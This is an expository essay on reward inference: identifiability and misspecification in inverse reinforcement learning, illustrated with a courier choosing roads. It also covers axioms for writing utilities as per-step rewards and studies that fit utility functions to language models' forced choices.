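How much this matters depends on what we want the reward for. If a van will drive on the same roads with the same odds, any reward that fits the courier's optimal policy is good enough to find that policy again. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that noisy behaviour is enough to rank all policies in that environment, not just find the best one, while an optimal policy usually isn't enough to rank them. Suppose there is also a toll road. A courier who always takes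 the motorway never shows whether he thinks the back road is better than the toll road, but one who errs according to the Boltzmann rule takes the road he thinks is better more often than the other.

### When the odds or the discount rate change

One reason for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour was that a reward should still be useful when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed. If the odds of different outcomes change for some actions, then whatever numbers we pick as the new average rewards for those actions, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives exactly those averages.

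The change in the odds can be tiny. Suppose the motorway is open 89 per cent of the time instead of 90. With a reward of 2.9 for E and −17.1 for M, the motorway's average at the old odds is 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 17.1 = 0.9, so this reward also fits everything the analyst has seen. At the new odds the average is 0.89 × 2.9 − 0.11 × 17.1 = 0.7, below the back road's 0.8. A courier with this reward would switch to the back road, while one with rewards of 1 and 0 would stay on the motorway.

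The courier's change of roads makes sense because he dreads a missed delivery so much that he will risk the motorway only if his chance of making the delivery is at least 89.5 per cent. The analyst has only seen him choose when that chance was 90 per cent.

This worst-case result shows that a bad reward is among those that fit the behaviour. Which one the analyst gets depends on her algorithm and her other assumptions. If she sets E to 1 and M to 0 and knows β, she can infer from the noisy choices at 90 per cent that L is 0.8. But a different kind of assumption can give her the wrong reward. For example, Ng and Russell's penalty for large rewards implied that the courier would rather miss the delivery than arrive late.

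The analyst can avoid redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, so that "take the motorway" has a single reward of 0.9. Skalse and colleagues note that their strong result doesn't hold for rewards of this form. But the 0.9 was an average over early and missed deliveries at the old odds, so it should change when the odds change, and she can't know by how much.

Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem. Suppose the courier can drive to the client by way of the junction, or do an errand at the depot that has a reward of 0.7 and ends his day. With a discount rate of 0.9, the drive is worth 0.9 whether its steps have the original rewards of 0 and 1 or the shaped rewards of 4.5 and −4, so he drives. If he becomes less patient and his discount rate falls to 0.5, the drive is worth 0.5 with the original rewards and 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 with the shaped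 ones. He would then do the errand if he had the original rewards, but would still drive if he had the shaped ones. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard behaviour models, a reward inferred at one discount rate may fail at another, however close the two rates are. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

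If two rewards would make the courier behave differently after a change of circumstances, the analyst can tell them apart by observing the courier before and after the change. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows when this works for agents who follow the maximum causal entropy model. The rewards in the paper depend only on the state and the action, so redistribution doesn't come up.

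They begin by counting. If there are 10 states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 10 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state. We can choose any value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward will then fit the policy:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

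where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The last two terms are potential shaping with −v as the potential. The policy therefore contains no information about how good it is to be in one state instead of another.

Suppose we observe the policies that one reward produces under two discount rates, or in two environments with different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two rates or environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. In the errand example, the courier's choices at discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would rule out the shaped rewards.

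The idea also works against redistribution. With β = 10 and the motorway open 90 per cent of the time, the courier takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. From this the analyst infers that

0.9 R(E) + 0.1 R(M) − R(L) = 0.1.

When flooding reduces the motorway's chance of being open to 20 per cent, he takes it about once in 400 mornings, so

0.2 R(E) + 0.8 R(M) − R(L) = −0.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.7 [R(E) − R(M)] = 0.7. With M at 0, E must be 1 and L must be 0.8, so the two sets of odds place L between M and E, as a standard gamble would.

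She has to be sure that the flood didn't change what he wants, and she needs accurate data. Cao and colleagues warn that the result becomes unstable if the two environments are too alike. If she observed the courier at 90 and 89 per cent, the difference between her equations would be 0.01 [R(E) − R(M)]. Misjudging one of his frequencies by one percentage point could put her estimate of the step from M to E out by half.

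Behaviour in one environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that plan for a known, finite number of steps in a deterministic environment. The known end helps because shaping adds the potential of the last state and no later step subtracts it. For example, a drive that stops at the junction has a return of 0 with the original rewards and 4.5 with the shaped ones.

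Whether a fixed end time narrows down the reward enough depends on the layout. Suppose a van can only shuttle between the depot and the client, with a choice of streets each way. If we add 1 to the reward for every outward trip and subtract 1 for every return trip, the totals for all plans of the same length change by the same amount, so the van's choices don't reveal the change. If the van can also wait at the depot, plans of the same length can contain different numbers of outward and return trips, so its choices reveal the change.

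Kim and colleagues consider an agent that can get from any state and action to any other. They prove that if the planning period is long enough, the agent's behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of its possible round trips have no common factor above 1. Being able to stand still is enough, because it counts as a round trip of length 1. The researchers advise neuroscientists who want to learn what a mouse values in a maze to build the maze so that the mouse can stand still.

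The positive result can fail in environments with chance. Kim and colleagues imagine an environment in which every action leads to a completely random next state. One state may have a reward 10 higher than all the others, but no action makes that state more likely, so the agent chooses at random, just as it would if all the rewards were equal. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to environments with chance, provided that each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. The courier's depot doesn't meet this condition, because he has two roads and three possible next states there.

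### When the analyst is wrong about his beliefs

All these theorems assume that the analyst knows the odds the courier has in mind. Suppose he believes the motorway has a 10 per cent chance of being closed, and he always takes it. The analyst, relying on an old traffic report, assumes that they both put the chance at 50 per cent. With E at 1 and M at 0, she concludes that L is worth at most 0.5 to him, because otherwise he would have taken the back road. In fact L is worth 0.8 to him. If she programs a van to value L at 0.5, it will take the motorway when the road has a 60 per cent chance of being open, but the courier would not.

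The analyst's error here has the opposite sign from her error about the courier who remembered last year's roadworks. He was more pessimistic than she assumed, so she put L too high.

A good fit to richer data does not show that the analyst is right either. Suppose the courier follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. After one bulletin he thinks the motorway has a 90 per cent chance of being open, and after another he thinks it has a 70 per cent chance. He takes it on 73 per cent of mornings after the first bulletin and on 27 per cent after the second. The analyst assumes that he puts the chances at 50 and 30 per cent. From his choices after the first bulletin she infers that the motorway is better by 0.1, so L must be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. From his choices after the second she infers that it is worse by 0.1, so L must be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Her two estimates agree, but the courier's actual beliefs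 give L = 0.8 in both cases.

She could have used Savage's method to measure the courier's belief that the motorway was open, by letting him choose between winning a prize if it was open and winning the same prize if one of a certain number of lottery tickets was drawn. This works at least if the prize is worth the same to him whether or not the motorway is open, but a record of his driving contains no such bets. She could also ask him what he expects, which would be the simplest remedy if his answers are reliable.

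People can also be wrong about which options they have. Suppose a courier has never heard of a short cut that would always get his van to the client early. An analyst who assumes that he knows about it will infer that he likes arriving late at least as much as arriving early, because he keeps turning down a guaranteed early arrival. Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied such mistakes about the set of options in 2020 and, as Skalse and Abate report, found that they can be catastrophic.

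Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true one. The distance runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they are as different as possible. Potential shaping, redistribution and changes of unit don't affect it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst has the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, no bound smaller than 0.5 on this distance is guaranteed.

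An example with two couriers shows why. Both believe that the motorway is open 90 per cent of the time. One has rewards of 1 for E and 0 for M, and the other has 2.9 and −17.1. Both have 0.8 for L, so they behave identically. An analyst who assumes that they put the probability at 89 per cent must therefore infer the same reward for both. But at 89 per cent the two couriers' rewards rank the roads in opposite orders, so the distance between those rewards is 1. The inferred reward must then be at least 0.5 from one of them.

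Skalse and Abate prove the same for a wrong discount rate, and find this more surprising because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. These are again worst cases. An analyst who assumed 89 per cent would infer an L of 0.79 for the courier with rewards of 1 and 0, which is not a serious error. But she can't tell from the behaviour whether she is observing him or the man who dreads missed deliveries.

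### Separating wants from mistakes

Even if the analyst knows the courier's beliefs, she has to decide which of his choices show what he wants and which are mistakes. Could she learn both his wants and his mistakes from his behaviour? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner is a behaviour model that the analyst doesn't know in advance. The pair fits if the planner turns the reward into the observed policy.

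For the courier who takes the back road every day, all of these fit:

- He wants to take the back road (reward 1, against 0 for the motorway), and he always does what he most wants.
- He wants to take the motorway (reward 1, against 0 for the back road), and he always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He doesn't want anything (reward 0 for both), and he takes the back road whatever the rewards are.
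- He wants to arrive early, and he avoids the motorway because he wrongly believes that it is still full of roadworks.

We can construct the first three pairs for any policy, including one that covers every environment the courier might face. Watching him on more roads therefore doesn't help, although it did help with potential shaping and redistribution, where the analyst knew the planner and was missing only the reward.

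We could try to choose between the pairs by simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the policy or the pair. Suppose the shortest program for the courier's policy has length K. We can turn it into a program for the first pair by adding "give a reward of 1 to whatever this policy does, and pick the action with the highest reward". This adds a fixed number of symbols, however complicated the policy is. No pair that fits can have a program much shorter than K, because running the pair's planner on its reward produces the policy. The first pair is therefore within a fixed length of the simplest possible explanation, and similar arguments apply to the second and third.

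The true explanation will usually be longer, because it has to describe what the courier wants, how he forms beliefs and where his memory fails him. This includes information that his policy doesn't contain, such as which of his choices reflect what he wants and which are mistakes.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't settle whether the courier wants something or wants to avoid it. For any planner p and reward R that fit his behaviour, let p′ be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then does what p would do. Then p′ with −R produces the same policy as p with R, and its description is longer only by the instruction to change the sign. If R is what the courier wants, a helper who settled on −R would work as hard as possible against his wishes.

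The "fixed length" may still be large, and it depends on the programming language. The sensible pair might have the shortest description in a language where it takes many symbols to describe a planner that defeats its own ends. But we would have to design the language for that purpose, which would mean assuming that people mostly pursue what they want, rather than learning this from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs some normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them.

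### Does everything maximise some utility?

The pair in which the courier simply wants to take the back road uses the same trick that gave the jammed van a utility function. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the trick to every object in the universe. If the actual consequences of an object's behaviour have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the object maximises utility perfectly.

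According to the reply, Shah's logic holds, but we should ask whether it is a good idea to describe something as maximising expected utility, rather than whether we can. If it is a good idea, on this argument, the thing's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to us.

A test of this kind does separate the courier from the twitching robot. To write down the robot's utility function we need a list of all its twitches, and the function adds nothing to that list. The courier's utility of 0.8 for L lets us predict which road he will take at odds we have never seen him face. Describing him as maximising utility is useful because one number replaces a long list of choices.

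But the test doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Describing the courier as having a reversed reward and a reversed planner is just as compact and makes the same predictions. We can therefore have good evidence that a system is organised around some goal and still need an assumption to say which goal it is.

Some assumptions about the reward are easy to defend because they rest on evidence other than behaviour. If a company has trained a self-driving van for years by scoring how many parcels arrive on time, we can fairly guess that the van isn't maximising a reward for circling the depot. The guess could still be wrong, because training may produce a van that maximises something other than what the company scored.

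### How wrong can the behaviour model be?

In practice, analysts assume a model of behaviour and hope it is nearly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model tolerates. These depend on how much the analyst wants to know about the reward.

A single error violates the assumption that people always choose the best action. If she only wants to find the best policy in the environment where she observed the courier, she can instead assume the Boltzmann rule, as long as he takes the best road more often than any other in every situation and has some chance of taking every road. The courier who misreads his delivery sheet one time in 20 meets this condition, although his mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

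The observer can recover the ranking of all policies if she is wrong about β, but not if she is wrong about anything else in the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the courier has three roads and takes the best one 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise he misreads the sheet and picks one of the other two at random. Each of them gets 2.5 per cent of his trips, so the Boltzmann rule implies that they are equally good, even if one makes him a few minutes late and the other always makes him miss the delivery. The maximum causal entropy model has the same limitation.

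Skalse and Abate show that a slight error in the behaviour model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any continuous behaviour model, meaning one in which small changes to the reward lead to small changes in behaviour. Suppose the motorway is open 90 per cent of the time, L is worth 0.899 to the courier, and β is 10. He takes the motorway on 50.25 per cent of mornings. If some habit that the model leaves out reduces this to 49.75 per cent, the analyst will infer that L is worth 0.901 and that the back road is better. With only two roads, reversing their ranking puts the inferred reward at the largest possible distance from the true one.

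In this example, taking the wrong road lowers the courier's reward by only 0.001. The distance ignores the size of the rewards, so a trivial reversal counts as much as a serious one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, where the agent hardly cares what happens, and that such rewards may be rare. Their results on wrong odds and wrong discount rates don't depend on this indifference, and seem to merit more concern.

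Joey Hong and colleagues had studied the same question in 2023 but measured the error by the plain numerical distance between two rewards. Skalse and Abate object that rewards can be close by this measure and still favour very different behaviour. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assumed a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

Other researchers have tried to make the behaviour models more realistic. Skalse and Abate mention work by Sumeet Singh and colleagues on people who are sensitive to risk, and an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) that drew on many models from psychology. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. This result is more encouraging than the theorems, which only rule out a guarantee.

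The analyst could also learn the behaviour model from data. On some days the company could pay the courier purely by the number of early arrivals, so that she knew what he was after and could study his mistakes. If she assumed that he made the same mistakes on ordinary days, she could then allow for them. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps in 2019, and reported serious practical difficulties.

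Skalse's (2025) doctoral thesis, also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brings the theoretical results together and lists a newer paper on agents who don't discount the future at a constant rate. Many psychologists think people are like this. Suppose the courier divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. A lie-in on Monday is worth 5 to him, and a bonus for starting early that day, paid on Tuesday, is worth 8. A week before that Monday, the lie-in is worth 5/8 = 0.63 and the bonus 8/9 = 0.89, so he plans to get up early. On Monday morning, the lie-in is worth 5 and the bonus 8/2 = 4, so he stays in bed.

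No reward with a constant discount rate γ fits both choices, because whether 8γ is more than 5 doesn't depend on the day. An analyst who assumes a constant rate has to treat either the plan or the lie-in as a mistake. If she uses the right discounting formula, she can predict both, but she still has to decide whether a van meant to help him should wake him on Monday.

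## When a utility over whole histories can be written as a reward for each step

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the courier's utility for a whole history is the discounted sum of the rewards for its steps. If his preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the four axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives each whole day's work a utility, but it doesn't guarantee that this utility is such a sum of rewards for the separate deliveries.

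Many researchers assume that a utility over whole histories can be written as a reward for each step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

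### Rewarding the change in utility

Bowling and colleagues describe a history as a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it. They apply the four axioms to lotteries over histories of any finite length. This gives a utility function u, which they set to 0 for the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. We can then always define a reward as the change in utility. If the courier has history h behind him and takes step t, the reward is

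r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. When we add up these rewards over a day, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave the utility of the whole day.

But this reward may depend on everything that happened before the step. Suppose the courier now makes many deliveries a day, and a day with n deliveries has utility √n for him. He prefers four deliveries for certain, with utility 2, to an even chance of nine or none, with expected utility 1.5. The change in utility is 1 for his first delivery, 0.41 for his second and 0.17 for his ninth, although he does the same thing each time.

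Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a memoryless (Markov) reward, which depends only on the current step. If each delivery has a reward of 1, then without discounting, four deliveries are worth 4 and the gamble is worth 4.5. A van with this reward would therefore take the gamble that the courier turns down.

### The fifth axiom

To guarantee a memoryless reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It says that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries over histories A and B, the agent is indifferent between

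- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

Suppose the courier has an even chance of a good week or a bad week, and he has to visit the dentist before one of them. If γ is 1 for the visit, the axiom requires him not to care which week it comes before. If γ is 1/2, the probabilities in the two lotteries become 2/3 and 1/3, and a visit beforehand halves the difference in utility between the two weeks.

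We can see this by writing the indifference in terms of utilities and rearranging:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

The factor γ(t) can depend on the step but not on what comes after it. If we let B be the empty history and write r(t) for the utility of taking step t and then stopping, we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four lottery axioms and this fifth one if and only if, for some r and γ, the expected value of a utility function of this form represents those preferences. With γ fixed at 0.9, the utility function is the ordinary discounted return.

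The preferences determine r up to a positive scale factor. They also determine γ, unless the agent is indifferent between all histories. Potential shaping is no longer possible, because the agent now also ranks unfinished histories, such as a drive that stops at the junction.

### A courier with no memoryless reward

The courier who values n deliveries at √n satisfies the four lottery axioms, because he maximises expected utility. But no r and γ fit his preferences if every delivery counts as the same step. One delivery has utility 1, so r = 1. Two deliveries have utility √2, so 1 + γ × 1 = √2 and γ is about 0.414. Three deliveries would then have utility 1 + 0.414 × 1.414 = 1.586, but √3 is 1.732. Changing the unit of utility doesn't help, because it rescales r and leaves γ the same.

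With r = 1 and γ = 0.414, four deliveries are worth 1.66 and an even chance of nine or none is worth 0.85, so the model correctly predicts that he will choose the four deliveries. The problem appears when the chance of nine is 80 per cent. That gamble is worth 1.37 in the model, which therefore predicts that he will still choose four deliveries. He prefers the gamble, because his expected utility from it is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

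Cautious preferences can still fit a memoryless reward. Another courier might value his first delivery at 1, his second at 0.8, his third at 0.64 and so on. He also turns down the even chance of nine deliveries or none, but his preferences fit the recursion with γ = 0.8. This γ may just mean that each delivery makes him care less about the next, not that he is impatient.

Only the first courier's past affects how he ranks the same options. Suppose he has already made 16 deliveries and can choose between four more for certain and an even chance of nine more or none. The first option has utility √20, or about 4.47, and the second has an expected utility of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5, so he now takes the gamble he turned down in the morning. This seems reasonable, because a few parcels matter less to him after a good day.

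### Adding the past to the state

Including the day's count in the state solves the problem. A delivery after k others is then a different step for each k, with a reward of √(k + 1) − √k and γ = 1. The first four rewards are 1, 0.414, 0.318 and 0.268, which add up to 2, and the first nine add up to 3. These are the same changes in utility as before, but the state now includes everything about the past that affects the reward.

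This defence of the reward hypothesis is always available, because any utility function over histories yields a memoryless reward if the state contains the whole past. But then no state occurs twice, and an algorithm can't apply what it has learned in one state to another unless it knows which differences between histories matter. Like the reply to Allais that appealed to regret, this defence leaves us to decide which details to include.

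*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that must be added for problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step they have in common. The √n courier needs to remember only how many parcels he has delivered, because he doesn't care which he delivered first.

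Decisions that take a running total into account can also express other goals, such as keeping that total within a certain range (Ávila Pires and colleagues, 2025, as described in Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*).

Bowling and colleagues also recommend adding information to the state when an agent dislikes variation in its total reward. In their example, the agent first gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it picks whichever number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it has to remember the first number.

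They attribute the failure to their fifth axiom. But an agent that maximises its average total minus, say, three times the variance also violates independence. It prefers 1 to 0, yet it would rather have 0 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. With a larger state, a reward can produce the right choice in the example but can't represent all of this agent's preferences between lotteries. The √n courier illustrates the fifth axiom better because he satisfies the other four.

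### Multipliers and variable discounts

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a condition that is easier to interpret, called memorylessness. When two lotteries over future steps follow the same past, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that past was. The √n courier violates this condition when he changes his mind about the gamble after 16 deliveries.

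If preferences satisfy the lottery axioms and memorylessness, each step has a reward and a multiplier m(t) that scales the utility of everything after it. The multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1, which gives what follows more weight. The table shows how stronger conditions restrict the utility function.

| Condition added to the four lottery axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
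|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Additivity is the condition needed to write the utility as a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is an even stronger condition, requiring that only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that path-obliviousness suits chess but not figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance.

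Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a discount that varies with the state and action. This discount can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. Pitis applies the axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy rather than to histories.

Pitis's main example is a walker who follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path. The walker can climb down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table gives the utilities he assigns to seven plans, and the returns from a reward fitted to the walker's best plans with a fixed discount rate of 0.9.

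| Plan | Utility | Return with the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path: go down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path: take one step along, then go down | 70 | 70 |
| High path: go down to the low path at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path: take one step along, then go down | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

The fitted reward puts the last two plans in the wrong order, and so would a reward fitted with any other fixed discount rate γ below 1. To match the table, the reward must be 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The first is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path always comes out better. If the discount is instead 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path, rewards of 0 and 25 give the correct utilities for both paths.

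Pitis proves that for any preferences satisfying his axioms and any fixed discount rate below 1, there is a reward that makes the agent's best policy optimal. This reward also gives the correct utility to any single action followed by the best policy. An analyst who sees only optimal behaviour therefore cannot detect any errors in the utilities the reward gives to other policies.

But if a rockfall closes the way down to the low path, a walker on the high path should stay there, because staying is worth 50 and moving to the middle path for good is worth −2. The fitted reward assigns −30 to staying and −20 to moving, so a robot using it would move down.

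### Tasks that no memoryless reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider a designer who knows which policies are acceptable and wants a reward that makes them better than all others. They prove that such a reward doesn't always exist.

We can adapt one of their examples to the courier. Suppose the company wants him to use each road once in two days, in either order, and the state records only the day. Let M₁ and M₂ be the discounted rewards for taking the motorway on the first and second day, and B₁ and B₂ those for the back road. The two acceptable plans have returns of M₁ + B₂ and B₁ + M₂. These add up to the same total as M₁ + M₂ and B₁ + B₂, the returns from using the same road twice, so the acceptable plans can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. If the state on the second day includes the road he took on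 the first, the company can reward him for switching.

Another task they consider is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In another of their examples, the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude that case because they compare policies by the resulting histories, and two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories.

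Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that, in polynomial time, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

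Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of memoryless rewards. For example, the company could count motorway trips and back-road trips separately and require at least one of each. According to Bowling and colleagues, preferences that need several rewards violate at least one of their axioms.

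### Fitting a reward to an agent that has none

An algorithm that looks for a memoryless reward will usually return one even if none represents the agent's preferences. Suppose the analyst's record leaves out how many deliveries the courier has made. The courier repeatedly chooses between four more deliveries and the gamble on nine or none. Half the time he has made no deliveries yet and always turns the gamble down, and half the time he has made 16 and always takes it.

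In her data, he takes the gamble half the time in what looks like a single situation. If she assumes the Boltzmann choice rule, she will conclude that he is indifferent between the two options. If she also assumes that each delivery has a reward of 1, with no discounting, the gamble is better by 0.5 and only β = 0 fits, which means he chooses at random. In fact he has made no mistakes. Her error will persist however many days she records, unless she also records the count.

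Pitis suggests that inverse reinforcement learning should fit a variable discount along with the reward. This would help with the walker on the cliff, but not with the √n courier, whose preferences aren't memoryless. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a fitted reward may not adequately capture an agent's preferences unless they satisfy additivity.

Recent work that allows for other errors can still depend on a memoryless reward. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) lets the expert follow a policy that the learner can't reproduce, but assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and action. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the expert be suboptimal, but assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. Neither assumption holds for the √n courier if the state omits his count.

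The analyst can test for the problem by offering the courier the same choice after different histories. If his answer changes, she should look for something to add to the state. She can't learn what to add from Haskell's method, because it starts from a complete set of preferences, including preferences between different pasts. She also needs to rule out other explanations, such as a change in his beliefs. If he took the gamble after 16 deliveries because he had heard that the roads were clear, adding the delivery count to his reward would be a mistake.

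## Utility functions fitted to language models

The analyst misjudged the courier because her record left out how many parcels he had already delivered. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by asking each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. They can also repeat a question as often as they like and ask about any outcome they can describe. Several groups have fitted utility functions to models this way.

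When researchers say that a language model has a utility function, they may mean only that its choices rank outcomes consistently. Or they may mean that its choices between gambles maximize expected utility, or that it acts to bring about the outcomes with the highest utility. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models, the newest from 2024, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Some outcomes concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others concern the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. The model had to state its preference by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times,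 because a model's answer to the same question can vary.

To turn the answers into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as fluctuating from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model is assumed to pick whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities fluctuate independently,

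P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both variances are ½ and the model picks x over y 95 per cent of the time, the two means are about 1.64 apart. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the answers, and the means serve as the utilities.

In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in fewer than one in a hundred sets of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce them in a quarter of sets on average, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after long stretches of software code.

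This is good evidence that larger models' answers follow an order, so an ordinal utility function describes them well. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, and the models could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the result isn't trivial. But outcomes such as a kayak, an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty are easy to rank, so a low rate of cycles is weaker evidence about close decisions.

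The paper's most striking numbers depend mainly on this order. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this by fitting a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then finding numbers of lives with equal utility. Stretching the utility scale wouldn't change which outcomes have equal utility, and the curve matters only for numbers of lives that the researchers didn't ask about.

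The same model can produce very different rankings depending on the character it is told to play. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities when it answered as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. When the prompt names no character, the ranking may describe the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to imitate. We can still use it to predict the assistant's choices, but we should attribute it to the model together with a prompt.

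### What a forced answer can hide

Mazeika and colleagues also report that preferences become more complete as models grow. Their evidence is that larger models choose more decisively and pick the same option more consistently when the order is swapped. But completeness requires an agent to rank the options, and a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will produce a letter whether or not it has a ranking.

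When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order. The researchers interpret always picking A as expressing indifference, and count it as choosing each option half the time. To support this, they show that it makes the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

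A preferential gap, where an agent ranks neither option above the other but isn't indifferent either, could produce the same answers. We could check by raising the offer to $3,100. If GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, it should now take the money in both orders. If it still picks A both times, it may have a gap, or its bias towards the letter A may outweigh a slight preference for the money.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how strongly models favour a letter. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every possible word or word fragment. The software then picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature setting. This is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1/τ. Programmers built the rule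 into this software, whereas it was an assumption about the courier. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in seven of the models and relied mostly on repeated answers for the other five.

The rule applies to everything a model writes, so it doesn't show that the scores measure how much the model values a portfolio. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. If the scores depended only on the portfolio, each letter would get half the probability. In nine of the 12 models, one letter got more than 95 per cent of the probability on average.

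Suppose the letter A adds 6 to an option's score, and the money's score is otherwise 1 higher than the car's. At a temperature of 1, the model will pick A more than 99 per cent of the time in both orders. If we average the frequencies, as Mazeika and colleagues do, the model chooses the money 50.3 per cent of the time and looks indifferent. Buchanan and Foster average the scores instead, which cancels the effect of the letter and leaves the difference of 1, at which the model would choose the money 73 per cent of the time.

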